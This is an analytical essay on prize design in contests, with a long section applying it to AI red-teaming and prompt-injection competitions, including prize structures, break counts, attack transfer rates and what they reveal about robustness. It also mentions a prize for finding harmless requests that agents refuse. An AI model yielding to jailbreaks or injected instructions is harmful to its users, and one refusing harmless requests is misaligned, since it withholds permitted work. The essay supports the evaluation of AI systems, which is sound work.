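In both columns, money is most effective in the first prize. Baranski and Goel prove that this always holds when costs are constant and there is any uncertainty about skill, which refutes the economist Dana Sisak's conjecture that several prizes might be best in such contests. But the advantage can be tiny, as in the first column, where moving money from the second prize to the first hardly changes anything.

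The effect of making prizes below first place more unequal depends on the mix of strong and weak contestants. If most contestants are strong, a fifth prize mostly goes to strong contestants who finished low, which reduces the penalty for finishing low. If most are weak, a fifth prize gives them something they can realistically win, so moving money from fifth place to third would reduce effort.

### A second prize when one contestant is far ahead

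In Baranski and Goel's model, all contestants draw their skill from the same distribution. The case for a second prize is stronger when everyone can see that one contestant is much better than the rest. *Incentive effects of second prizes* (Szymanski and Valletti, 2004) shows that when one of three contestants is very strong, a second prize can get the most effort out of all three.

Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 for the strong contestant and 10 for each of two weak ones, and the organiser runs a lottery contest with a single prize of 100. The strong contestant exerts 8.6 units of effort and wins about 90% of the time. The weak contestants exert 0.45 each, bringing the total to 9.5. If the organiser instead pays 85 to the winner and 15 to a runner-up, drawn from the remaining two in the same way, the weak contestants compete mainly with each other for the second prize and roughly double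 their effort to 0.89 each. Their extra effort also improves their chances of winning the first prize, so the strong contestant responds by raising its effort to 9.6. Total effort rises to 11.4.

A second prize raises total effort only if the gap between the strong and weak contestants is large. If effort costs the weak contestants twice as much as the strong one, a second prize of 10 lowers total effort from 40 to 37.7. In this example, a small second prize starts to raise total effort when the weak contestants' costs are about 3.2 times the strong one's.

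### Prizes that only some people can win

The drawback of a second prize is that the favourite can win it too. The organiser can instead reserve a prize for a named group. For example, an annual fireworks contest in Tarragona had a main prize open to everyone and another for Catalan firms. In 2009, a local firm won both.

Dahm and Esteve-González (2018), in *Affirmative Action Through Extra Prizes*, study this arrangement in a lottery contest where the organiser takes the reserved prize out of the main one. If the fund is 100 and the organiser reserves 35, a member of the weaker group who makes an effort of *e* has this expected payoff:

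65 × *e* / (everyone's effort) + 35 × *e* / (the group's effort) − cost

Members of the group have more reason to try because the same effort gives them a chance at both prizes, while everyone else competes only for the 65.

In one example, the favourite can produce about ten times as much effort for the same cost as either of the other two contestants. Reserving 35% of the money raises total effort by about 45%. The combined effort of the two weaker contestants rises from 0.9 to 3.1. The favourite's effort rises from 8.8 to 11.1, even though the main prize is about a third smaller, because the favourite's chance of winning it has fallen from 90% to 78%.

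The gain is larger when a lone favourite is further ahead. If the other two can produce only a twentieth as much for the same cost, reserving 40% of the money raises total effort by about 90%.

With two strong and two weak contestants, though, the strong ones already compete hard with each other, and a prize reserved for the weak ones raises total effort only if their ability is between 33% and 80% of the strong ones'. Below that range, the prize attracts contestants who add very little effort, and above it, the weak contestants would compete hard anyway. If the weak contestants' ability is 55% of the strong ones', the best reserved prize is about 6.5% of the fund and raises total effort by about 5%. In Dahm and Esteve-González's examples with ten contestants, the best share was never more than 12%.

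At least two members of the group must compete for the reserved prize. If only one does, that person can win it without effort, and total effort falls.

For the contest with costs of 1, 10 and 10, a reserved prize does better than a second prize but much worse than a handicap:

| Rule | Total effort |
|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 9.5 |
| Prizes of 85 and 15 | 11.4 |
| Main prize of 64, reserved prize of 36 | 14.0 |
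| One prize of 100 with the best handicap | 28.8 |

However, the organiser has to know how much better the favourite is to set the handicap. The organiser can reserve a prize with only a list of who belongs to the weaker group, but still needs some idea of the gap in ability to choose the prize's size.

Some organisers care mainly about one group's effort, as when a conference wants more good papers from students. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Contests to Incentivize a Target Group*, compare two ways to encourage that effort when only the contestants know their own skill. If every prize is open to all, the organiser should pay the same amount to everyone who finishes above a certain rank. That cutoff depends on how common and how skilled the group is. If only members of the group can win, the organiser should give a single prize to the one who ranks highest.

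Either an open prize or a group-only prize can draw more effort from the group, even when its members are as skilled as everyone else. Suppose five entrants compete for 100 of prize money, with skill again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each entrant has a 50% chance of belonging to the group, members exert 33.3 units of effort for an open prize and 37.5 for a group-only prize. If the chance is 10%, they exert 6.7 units for the open prize and only 2.9 for the group-only prize, because a member will probably have no rivals for the group-only prize and need not try.

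### A trial with schoolchildren

In *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2016) tested reserved prizes with 992 students at ten schools in Utah. The students took a practice version of a national mathematics exam, had ten days to use a website with 125 practice problems, and then took the real exam. The top 30% in each competition won between $4 and $34.

Cotton and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of two rules. Under the first, two neighbouring grades competed together, so seventh graders faced eighth graders with an extra year of mathematics. Under the second, each grade had its own share of the prizes, in proportion to its number of students. The younger students could not also compete for the older students' prizes, so the second rule was closer to separate brackets than to Dahm and Esteve-González's extra prize.

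Among the younger students, having their own prizes raised the share who used the website from about 7% to 16%, and the average time spent on it from about 3 to 8.5 minutes. Their exam scores rose by 0.6 questions out of 25, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The older students' use of the website did not clearly change, and their average exam score was almost the same under both rules.

The extra practice on the website probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. If only the additional users had improved, each would have needed to get about seven more questions right. More likely, the prizes led many students to study elsewhere or concentrate harder during the exam. Cotton and colleagues accept that greater concentration may be part of the explanation.

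Seventh graders did better on average, and those in the middle half of the score distribution gained between 17% and 43% of a standard deviation, but the very best did worse. *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020) predicts this pattern. The best younger students could already win good prizes against the older ones, and they could win them with less work against their own grade. An organiser looking for the single best newcomer should therefore be wary of giving newcomers a separate contest.

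### Paying for results instead of rank

In the schemes described so far, a contestant's pay depends on finishing ahead of somebody. An organiser can instead pay a fixed amount per result, which economists call a piece rate. Lazear and Rosen found that the right prizes give risk-neutral workers the same incentives as the best piece rate.

That equivalence holds only for equally skilled workers. In the earlier example of a noisy tournament, a prize spread of 100 led each of two equals to choose an effort of about 35, and a piece rate of 0.71 per unit of output would do the same. If one of them has a lead of 80 units in skill, each chooses an effort of only 13 for the prize, but still 35 for the piece rate, because under a piece rate neither worker's pay depends on the other's output.

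To pay people by output, the organiser has to measure how much each person produced, whereas a contest only requires it to see who did better. The organiser also can't fix the total payout in advance. If the task turns out to be easier than expected, everyone produces more and the organiser owes more, whereas a prize fund stays the same.

The organiser can also pay everyone who reaches a fixed standard. Suppose the prize is 50 for a score of 40, and each point costs a strong contestant 1 and a weak one 2. The strong contestant scores exactly 40. The weak one would have to spend 80 to earn 50, so does nothing.

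Adding an easier standard, such as a prize of 20 for a score of 9, would bring in the weak contestant, who can reach it at a cost of 18. But the strong contestant would then switch to the easy standard, which yields a profit of 11, compared with 10 from the hard one. To get the two working at different levels, the organiser would have to lower the hard standard to a score of 38, which raises the strong contestant's profit from it to 12. Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 used graded standards like these, offering £10,000, £15,000 or £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea, depending on its accuracy.

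A shared pool limits the bill and still pays for every result. The organiser fixes a sum, say 100, and divides it in proportion to output. With two contestants and a cost of 1 per unit, the first one's payoff is:

100 × *e*₁ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *e*₁

When a prize of 100 is divided in proportion to spending, each contestant's payoff equals the expected payoff in a lottery contest for the whole prize, where the same fraction is the chance of winning. Dahm and Esteve-González note that a risk-neutral contestant doesn't care whether the fraction is a share of the money or a chance of getting all of it. Two equal contestants therefore spend 25 each in either case, and the lottery contest's discouragement effects also apply when the prize is divided. People who dislike risk should prefer division, since equal contestants receive 50 each for certain instead of a 50% chance of 100.

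A shared pool pays for each unit of effort, as a piece rate does, but the rate depends on how much effort everyone else makes. When two equal contestants share a pool of 100, total effort is 50 and each unit earns 2. With ten, total effort is 90 and each unit earns 1.11, and with a hundred each unit earns 1.01, barely more than it costs. With many contestants, the organiser therefore gets effort worth nearly the whole pool, and the contestants make almost no profit. An organiser who wants them to come back may have to add money as the field grows.

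### Prizes that depend on several tasks

When a competition consists of several tasks, the organiser has to decide how much prize money to award for winning some of them. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two contestants with different costs who compete in several tasks at once. Each task is a general Tullock contest, and the organiser wants to maximise total effort.

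The best rule that treats both contestants alike gives all the prize money to a contestant who wins by a large enough margin, and otherwise splits it equally. If the rule may favour a particular contestant, the best one gives the weaker contestant a head start in wins, possibly zero, and pays all the money to whoever has more wins after the head start is added.

Effort depends on how often a single task decides the prize. Suppose there are three tasks and the stronger contestant wins each with probability 75%. If the prize goes to whoever wins the majority, a given task is decisive only when the contestants split the other two, which happens 37.5% of the time. If the weaker contestant instead has a head start of two wins, they need to win only one task, so the stronger contestant must win all three. A given task is then decisive when the stronger contestant wins the other two, which happens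 56% of the time, so total effort rises by half.

For most gaps, though, the head start is unnecessary. Fan and colleagues show that with an odd number of tasks, treating both contestants alike does not reduce effort as long as one's costs are no more than about 7.4 times the other's. With three tasks, the limit is 8.

The comparison assumes that each task depends heavily on luck. With three tasks, the power *r* in the formula can be at most ⅓, so someone who puts in twice as much effort as the opponent wins a task at most 56% of the time. In tasks where effort counts for more, the same gap in costs makes the results more lopsided, so a head start might become useful at a much smaller gap.

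When a contest is a series of matches, the organiser can also award prizes for individual matches. Sela and Tsahi, in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, find that how the prize money is divided doesn't affect total effort when the players are equal. When they are unequal, paying only the overall winner is never best, and the organiser gets more effort by also awarding a prize for the first match, the second or both.

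## Red-teaming and jailbreak competitions

AI companies and governments pay members of the public to attack AI systems because attackers keep inventing methods that a fixed set of tests would miss. Some competitions involve jailbreaks, in which a participant persuades a model to produce something its rules forbid. Others involve prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions reach an AI agent through something it reads, such as an email or a web page. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it has to keep changing its own security tests, and that competitions show what determined people can do to a particular system.

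### What the sponsor is paying for

A sponsor wants to learn about many different failures, including the hardest to find, and to measure how robust each system is. Contestants' total effort is a poor guide to whether a competition achieves these goals.

Suppose a system has ten hidden failures and each participant has a 30% chance of finding any one of them. Ten participants together find 9.7 on average, and twenty find practically all ten. Doubling the number of participants doubles the effort and the number of breaks, but most of the extra breaks are duplicates.

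The 2025 UK AISI challenge, the month-long competition from the first section, produced a lot of duplication. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted over 62,000 breaks across 22 models and 44 target behaviours (specific things an agent must not do), an average of about 64 for each combination of model and behaviour. When they turned the results into a benchmark, they kept at most five breaks per combination, 4,700 in total.

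Some breaks are also much more useful than others. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a later Gray Swan contest with 13 models and reran a selection of the successful attacks on all of them. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others, while attacks that had beaten one of the weakest never worked on the most robust. Counting breaks gives both kinds equal weight, although developers can learn about many systems at once from the first. Four of the five attack families that worked across the most scenarios each came from a single participant.

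To measure robustness, a sponsor needs similar effort on every system more than it needs a large total. Both contests hid the models' names, so participants couldn't choose targets by reputation. In the later one, the organisers also gave each participant the models in a random order. The UK AISI challenge banned participants from sharing breaks until 30 days after it ended. This prevents one person's discovery from raising everybody's count, but people then spend hours finding what others have already found.

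### The $171,800 prize list

The UK AISI challenge divided its prize money into five parts. The last column of the table is a judgement based on who could realistically win each part.

| Part | Amount | Share | How to win | Who has most reason to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | $86,000 | 50% | Finish high on number of breaks | Experts and persistent middling participants |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | 26% | Find any break early enough to count | People who can find many breaks |
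| First full breaks | $25,800 | 15% | Be first to break a model on all of a week's behaviours | The fastest experts |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | 6% | Find the most harmless requests that agents refuse | People willing to look for a different kind of failure |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | 3% | Be among the first 50 new users to find a break | Beginners |

The challenge ran in four waves, with new behaviours each Saturday. Gray Swan offered $10,500 to the top 40 participants in each of the first two waves, $20,000 to the top 60 in the third and $45,000 to the top 100 overall. According to Gray Swan's published results (2025), first place in the overall ranking paid $2,000, places six to ten paid $500 each, and the other 90 places averaged $389 each. This is a very flat division. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes a contest that paid all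 $10,000 to the top four teams, and *Agents of Chaos* paid one person per act. A flat division gives someone in 80th place a reason to continue, but gives the best participants little reason to outdo each other.

The top five in the overall ranking tied at 924 breaks, and speed decided their order. A participant could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour, so 22 models and 44 behaviours would allow at most 968 breaks, but two of the models joined late. The five-way tie suggests that 924 was the most anyone could get. The ranking therefore showed which of the five was fastest, not which was the best attacker. Speed matters little to a sponsor who will study the data for months, and rewarding it discourages people from looking for new methods when a familiar one works. A few harder targets would have separated the five better.

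Speed also affected the rest of their winnings. The people in fourth and fifth place found the same number of breaks, but fourth won $9,262 in total, the most of anyone in the top ten, and fifth won $3,659. Prizes for over-refusals and newcomers can explain at most $600 of the gap, so most of it must come from finding breaks before others did. Together, the top ten found 14% of the breaks and won 31% of the money.

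Shared pools pay for breaks whatever the participant's rank, so they matter most to people who are no longer beginners but are unlikely to place. The first two waves shared a pool of $15,000, and the other two waves had $15,000 each. Only the first 15,000 breaks in each pool counted, so a pool that reached this limit paid $1 per break and nothing for later ones. With 62,000 breaks across three pools, at least one pool must have reached the limit.

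Participants needed an average of 29 attempts per break, so at $1 per break and one minute per attempt, they would earn about $2 an hour. With pay this low, most of the effort must have come from people who hoped for a larger prize, wanted a reputation or enjoyed the work.

The pools also paid the same for a break on any model, although the hardest model took 68 attempts per break and the easiest took 15. The three hardest models still drew at least 98,000 attempts each, compared with between 57,000 and 76,000 for each of the three easiest. This is probably because of the limit of one break per combination, since someone who has already broken an easy model can earn more only by moving to a harder one.

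**First full breaks.** The first participant to break a model on every behaviour in a wave won $300. Being first on eight behaviours out of nine paid nothing, so this prize offered little to anyone but the fastest experts. It gave them a reason to work on the hardest models, because the bounties on the easy ones would have gone quickly. A sponsor who mainly wants to find the hardest failures could raise each bounty for every day it goes unclaimed, although participants might then delay submitting a break until the bounty rose.

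**Over-refusals.** A developer could make an agent almost unbreakable by having it refuse everything. The organisers therefore paid $500 to each of the 20 people who found the largest number of harmless requests that agents refused. Each person's entries had to differ meaningfully from one another, even across models, which was the strictest rule about variety on the list. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a small contest for visitors to a hacking conference, went further and gave four prizes of $250 for the most interesting entries. The drawback is that someone has to judge what is interesting, while software can count breaks.

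**Newcomers.** The first 50 new users to find a break each received $100. Unlike the reserved prizes in the last section, this one did not depend on doing better than the other newcomers. One break was enough, so the prize gave a beginner no reason to look for more. Anyone who had scored in an earlier competition was ineligible, and the organisers banned second accounts, which an expert could have used to pose as a beginner.

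Participants received no money until they had earned $100 across all the prizes. The newcomer prize was exactly $100, so it met this threshold by itself. Someone who earned money only from the pools would have needed 20 breaks at $5 each or 100 at $1 each. Smaller sums carried over to later competitions, so participants lost them only if they never came back, which gave them a small reason to return. In the end, 161 of almost 2,000 participants received money.

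The waves probably helped more with people who started late or badly. Someone who joined in the third week could start from zero in that week's ranking and compete for its prize pool, whereas they might have given up on a single month-long ranking. They were still far behind in the overall ranking, which carried the most prize money.

### Who takes part

Many people who sign up for these contests never start. In a 2025 event run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. About 98% of the active participants (roughly 213 people) solved the first task, and about 34% (roughly 74) solved the last.

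The next table compares three Gray Swan contests. The figures for the first come from Gray Swan (2024), and the prompt injection contest is the later one that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

| Contest | Prize money | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 | 158 |
| UK AISI challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1,800,000 | about 900 |
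| Prompt injection contest | $40,000 | 464 | 272,000 | 585 |

Participants contribute very unevenly, which the averages don't show. In the prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the breaks. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. If a change in the prizes led every occasional participant to make twice as many attempts, the total would rise by only 12%. Losing ten of the top 50 would reduce the total by more than that.

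Most people who try to break a model fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers its results up to December 2026, counted 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 had found a break. The others may stop because they get no reward, or they may be less interested to begin with, and it isn't possible to tell which from these figures.

Governments have also run public exercises, and have chosen participants in different ways. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on an exercise that limited entry by skill, requiring people to qualify online before attending an event in person. In the same year, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in AI models in several languages. Participants needed to know those languages and cultures, but didn't have to be skilled attackers.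 Choosing entrants with different knowledge may help find different failures more than any division of the prize money would, because a larger prize won't help someone notice an insult in a language they don't speak.

### Levels of difficulty

A competition can also sort participants by skill without rating them first, by offering tasks of increasing difficulty and letting people stop where they like. In *Agents of Chaos*, players unlocked three acts in order, and CrowdStrike labelled the second "intermediate" and the third "challenging". Players had to pass the easier acts to reach the hardest, so they couldn't gain by failing on purpose, as they might in brackets based on ratings.

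But levels don't protect beginners from experts the way brackets do, because every expert also had to play the first act and could win its $10,000. A beginner's best hope was that the experts would hurry on to the $70,000 in the third act. An organiser who wants beginners to have a real chance could limit each person to one act's prize, or pay a small fixed amount to everyone who completes the first act. Experts would also receive the fixed amount, so it would cost more than a prize reserved for newcomers.

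The easy levels are unlikely to teach a developer much about its system, since almost everyone can beat them. They are useful because they train people for the harder levels and show the organiser how good each person is. In the HackerOne and Hack The Box results, almost every active participant succeeded at something, but about two-thirds never solved the last task. Some could not do it, and others may have run out of time or decided it wasn't worth the effort.

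Gray Swan has tried other ways to help beginners. Its 2025 contest on dangerous reasoning, which had a $20,000 prize fund, opened with an unpaid warm-up week before two weeks with prizes. It has also run a weekly practice series, with points for breaks and recognition for taking part several weeks in a row. The series has no cash prizes, and the company presents it as training for the contests that do. Points cost the organiser nothing, so it can give them to everyone who improves. They are probably worth most to people who want to work in the field and can show their record to an employer.

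### The 2026 rounds

By December 2026 Gray Swan had run 19 public challenges and paid out more than $1 million. The largest was Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which began on October 20, 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that the organisers released new scenarios each week until November 2. The rules required a person to direct any AI agent being tested, and anyone who ignored an agent's bad behaviour would be barred from this and all later contests. Participants attacked models that had their usual safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted participants who have signed confidentiality agreements.

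The prize fund was more than seven times that of the earlier prompt injection contest. But the number of people who can do this work is limited, so in the short run much of the extra money may go to people who would have taken part anyway. In the longer run, it could lead more people to learn how. Gray Swan seems to have had this in mind, since its *Latest News* describes the challenge as a search for the next generation of red teamers. The company also offers certificates for completing its training and invites the best performers to do paid testing. Its chief executive told Kahn that the community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without a lot of work to keep it engaged.

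A newer contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from November 16 to 27 and covered 24 models. According to Gray Swan, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model and 11.4% against the easiest.

Developers also use such results as evidence of safety. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Indirect Prompt Injection Black among the outside evaluations of its model before release. Readers therefore need to know what a low number of breaks means.

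### What a low break count means

The number of breaks depends on how often people try as well as how often they succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that breaks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off.

OpenAI's o3 had the fewest breaks of any model in the UK AISI challenge, but it joined late and faced far fewer attempts than the model with the next fewest breaks, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attackers succeeded in 349 of 13,958 attempts against o3 (2.5%) and 1,613 of 110,089 against the Claude model (1.5%). At the same success rate, 110,089 attempts against o3 would have produced about 2,750 breaks.

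Dividing breaks by attempts removes this problem, but the resulting rate still depends on who makes the attempts. Suppose two systems are equally robust, and experts succeed in 5% of their attempts and beginners in 0.5%. Each system faces 1,000 attempts. If experts make half of the attempts on one system, it suffers 27.5 breaks on average. If they make only a tenth of the attempts on the other, it suffers 9.5 and looks almost three times as robust. A prize list that bores experts can have this effect without reducing the number of attempts. Zou and colleagues also note that o3's late arrival may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants had weeks of practice by then.

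Now suppose an attempt takes three minutes, a skilled participant values their time at $20 an hour, and one attempt in 200 succeeds. A break then costs $200 of time on average. If the prize is $50, no such participant will try, and the contest will record no breaks. A prize of $300 would be enough for one person working alone. But if three equally fast people compete for it, each can expect only $100, and they may all stay away. An unclaimed prize therefore suggests at most that a break costs more than the prize was worth to the people who considered trying. It is weak evidence about an attacker who could steal $10,000 by succeeding.

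Even an honest effort can miss a weakness. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 500 attempts have a 61% chance of all failing, but 5,000 have less than a 1% chance. A sponsor that claims nobody broke the system should therefore also report how many attempts people made and, ideally, who made them.

Dziemian and colleagues think the differences between models in the prompt injection contest were mostly real, rather than a result of uneven effort, because most models faced a similar number of people, between 130 and 160. That is only partly reassuring, because 50 people accounted for most of the effort and may have favored some models over others. The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, also faced fewer attempts (about 12,000) than the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro (19,600).

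Their reruns are better evidence, because every model faced nearly the same set of attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust by a wide margin, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the contest, no longer stood out. Attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, and against two other models more than half the time. The reruns have their own bias, since most of the attacks had first succeeded against weaker models. Still, the contest seems to have identified the strongest model correctly and exaggerated the weakness of the one that came last.

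### Testing the prizes themselves

No organiser of a red-teaming competition appears to have tested prize design by experiment, and comparing past contests provides little evidence of how prizes affect participants. Participants made more attempts each in the UK AISI challenge than in the two contests with smaller prize funds, but the challenge also lasted a month and had more target behaviours than the prompt injection contest.

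Organisers collect some of the data they would need. Gray Swan required participants in *Machine in the Middle* to complete a survey before the event to qualify for prizes, so that it could measure how much their skills improved. CAISI plans to use data from the prompt injection contest to advise on how to run future ones, and Dziemian and colleagues want the next contest to spread attention more evenly across models. None of this shows whether a different prize list would have produced better results.

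An experiment would be fairly easy to add, because Gray Swan already shows each participant anonymous models in a random order. It could also pay each participant $10 per break on a randomly chosen half of the models and $2 per break on the rest. If the same people found far more breaks on the better-paid models, a low count elsewhere would partly reflect low pay. Comparing each person with themselves matters because a few people find most of the breaks. If the organiser instead randomly split participants into two groups with different prize lists, the result could depend on which group included the ten best attackers.

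The comparison within each person has a weakness too, because participants might move their time from the $2 models to the $10 ones. That would show that prizes affect which models people work on, but not that they increase total effort. To test for an increase, the organiser could change the payment for all models from week to week, in a random order, and see whether people work more in the better-paid weeks.

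## Contests open to both people and AI systems

An AI system can produce a contest entry far more cheaply than a person can. Entrepreneur describes a test in which 300 judges reviewed ideas from people and from an AI. The 125 human entries took 2,520 hours and cost $2,555, or about $20 each, while the 730 AI entries took 5.5 hours and cost $27.01, or about 4 cents each. The human ideas were more novel, but the AI's were of higher quality and had greater financial value.

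Being able to make many attempts easily matters most when failed attempts carry no penalty. A program that makes 10,000 attempts can then find a failure that a person who makes 100 would probably miss, even if its attempts are no better than the person's. An organiser could remove this advantage by limiting the number of attempts, so that the result depends on the quality of each attempt.

### What low costs do to the models

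The AI entries in that test cost about 1/550 as much as the human ones. Suppose the same gap exists in a contest for a prize of 100, where each point costs a person 1. In a lottery contest, two people would score 25 each. If an AI system replaces one of them, it scores 99.6 and the remaining person scores 0.2. In an all-pay auction, two people would average 50 points each. Against the AI system, the person averages 0.1, while the system still averages 50 because a score of 100 is always enough to win. Replacing a person with the AI system therefore doubles the total score in the lottery contest and halves it in the auction, and the remaining person makes almost no effort in either.

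A second AI system with the same costs would make a much bigger difference, because the two systems would compete with each other. In the lottery contest their combined score would be 27,500, if the task allowed scores that high, and the person would have no reason to take part.

These calculations assume that every point has a cost. Much of an AI entrant's cost is in building the system before the contest, and the builder can reuse that system in later contests. Further attempts may then cost so little that a larger prize hardly changes how many the entrant makes.

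The contest models also assume that whoever makes the effort wants the prize. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Offering the language models money did not affect their performance. A prize can motivate only the people who decide whether to enter a system and how much to spend on running it.

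Finally, the models treat entrants as independent. One operator can enter several systems, and systems built on the same language model may find and miss the same failures. A sponsor could learn less from ten such entries than from ten people with the same success rate.

### Contests for people only

The simplest response is to ban automation. Gray Swan's general rules prohibit tools, scripts and bots that generate or submit jailbreaks, and require participants to write every submission by hand. The stated aims are fairness and authenticity. In the rules for its small DEF CON contest, Gray Swan also says it is interested in "human skill, not automation".

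A program that submits thousands of attempts is fairly easy to notice, but it is much harder to catch someone who asks a chatbot for ideas and types them in. The design platform 99designs bars AI-generated content from logo, illustration and icon contests, and lets clients decide whether to allow it in others. According to 99designs' *How should I declare the use of generative AI in contest entries?*, designers must declare any use of AI where a client allows it, so the platform relies partly on their honesty.

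Judges cannot reliably spot undeclared AI use. In *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive, 2024), participants guessed whether short creative texts came from a person or from AI. They correctly classified 61% of ChatGPT's texts and 63% of the human ones, while random guessing would get about half right.

### People and AI on one leaderboard

In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, put AI and human teams on the same leaderboard to find out how much outside teams could get AI to do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results of two contests run with Hack The Box. In both, teams solved security puzzles by finding a hidden piece of text.

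AI vs. Humans was a 48-hour contest with 20 puzzles that offered AI teams $7,500. Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one puzzle. Cyber Apocalypse, an annual event, had 62 puzzles and 8,129 registered teams. Two AI teams entered, with four agents between them.

| AI agent | AI vs. Humans: solved | AI vs. Humans: rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved | Cyber Apocalypse: rank |
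|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

The best AI team finished in the top 5% of registered teams in the first contest and roughly the top 10% in the second. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, it finished in the top 13% in the first and roughly the top 21% in the second. The second pair of figures is more informative because many registered teams may never have started.

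The choice of puzzles strongly affected the gap between people and AI. For the first contest, Palisade chose only cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that teams could solve on their own computers, to make it easy for AI teams to take part. In the second, about two-thirds of the puzzles required interacting with other machines, which Palisade's own agents could not do well. An organiser who wants a closer contest can therefore change the tasks as well as the scoring. But these results are from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since.

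The prize money probably did not explain who entered. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, so even the whole $7,500 would have paid them only $15 an hour. The person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours and solved as many puzzles as CAI in the first contest, though more slowly. Palisade also invited nine startups that build AI for hacking, and none accepted, although CAI's developers entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the startups did not need public proof of their skill, or already had it from elsewhere. A startup with a good reputation may also have more to lose from a low rank than to gain from a small prize.

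### Separate rankings at HackerOne

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In 2025 XBOW's automated tester became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. It then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, explains that the company wanted to find out whether an AI could match human hackers, and stopped trying to climb the leaderboard once it had an answer. An entrant that competes to test its ability gets much of the value of winning from its first win.

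As bots became more common on its platform, HackerOne began letting people view its *Leaderboards* for either individuals or collectives. Co-founder Michiel Prins says in the company's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that individuals, groups and sophisticated bots all contribute but "operate in fundamentally different ways", and that the new ranking gives a clearer picture of how they get their results.

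The boundary between individuals and collectives only roughly separates people from AI. A group of human researchers can be a collective, while one researcher who relies heavily on AI can presumably still rank as an individual. Bots can still take part in the programmes that pay for flaws, so HackerOne still gets reports of the flaws they find. The change affects who gets the prestige of a high rank, which may matter to researchers who use their rank to find work.

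HackerOne's rankings also take account of quality, with separate measures of how often a person's reports are valid and how serious the flaws are. These measures discourage an automated entrant from submitting thousands of doubtful reports, which would take little effort to write but a lot of effort for HackerOne's customers to check.

### Forecasting, where the gap is narrow

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses three rules for AI entrants, which it describes in an announcement for bot developers (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus gives the prize money for the autumn 2026 Cup.

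| Contest | Prize money | Rule for bots |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup | $5,000 | Appear on the leaderboard but cannot win prizes |
| Market Pulse | $7,500 | Compete with people for the same prizes |
| Bot tournament | $50,000 per season | Compete for their own prizes |

The Cup scores AI entries but excludes them from the official prizes, so people can see how they compare with the bots without losing prize money to them. AI companies lower the cost of entering the bot tournament by giving participants free use of their models.

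*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI came third. In the summer Cup, a bot was in first place on August 20, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). When that contest ended in September, AI systems had the top two places, and the news agency AFP reported that no AI had won before. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who comes first.

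Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. When the same professionals and bots were ranked individually, professionals took the top four places. This is consistent with the Cup result, because the entrants and questions differed and both results suggest that the best people and the best bots are now about equally good at forecasting.

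The professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. A handicap based on the 2025 results would have given the bots far too much help a year later. Handicaps for people can use years of past results, but an AI entrant's skill can change whenever its developer switches to a new model.

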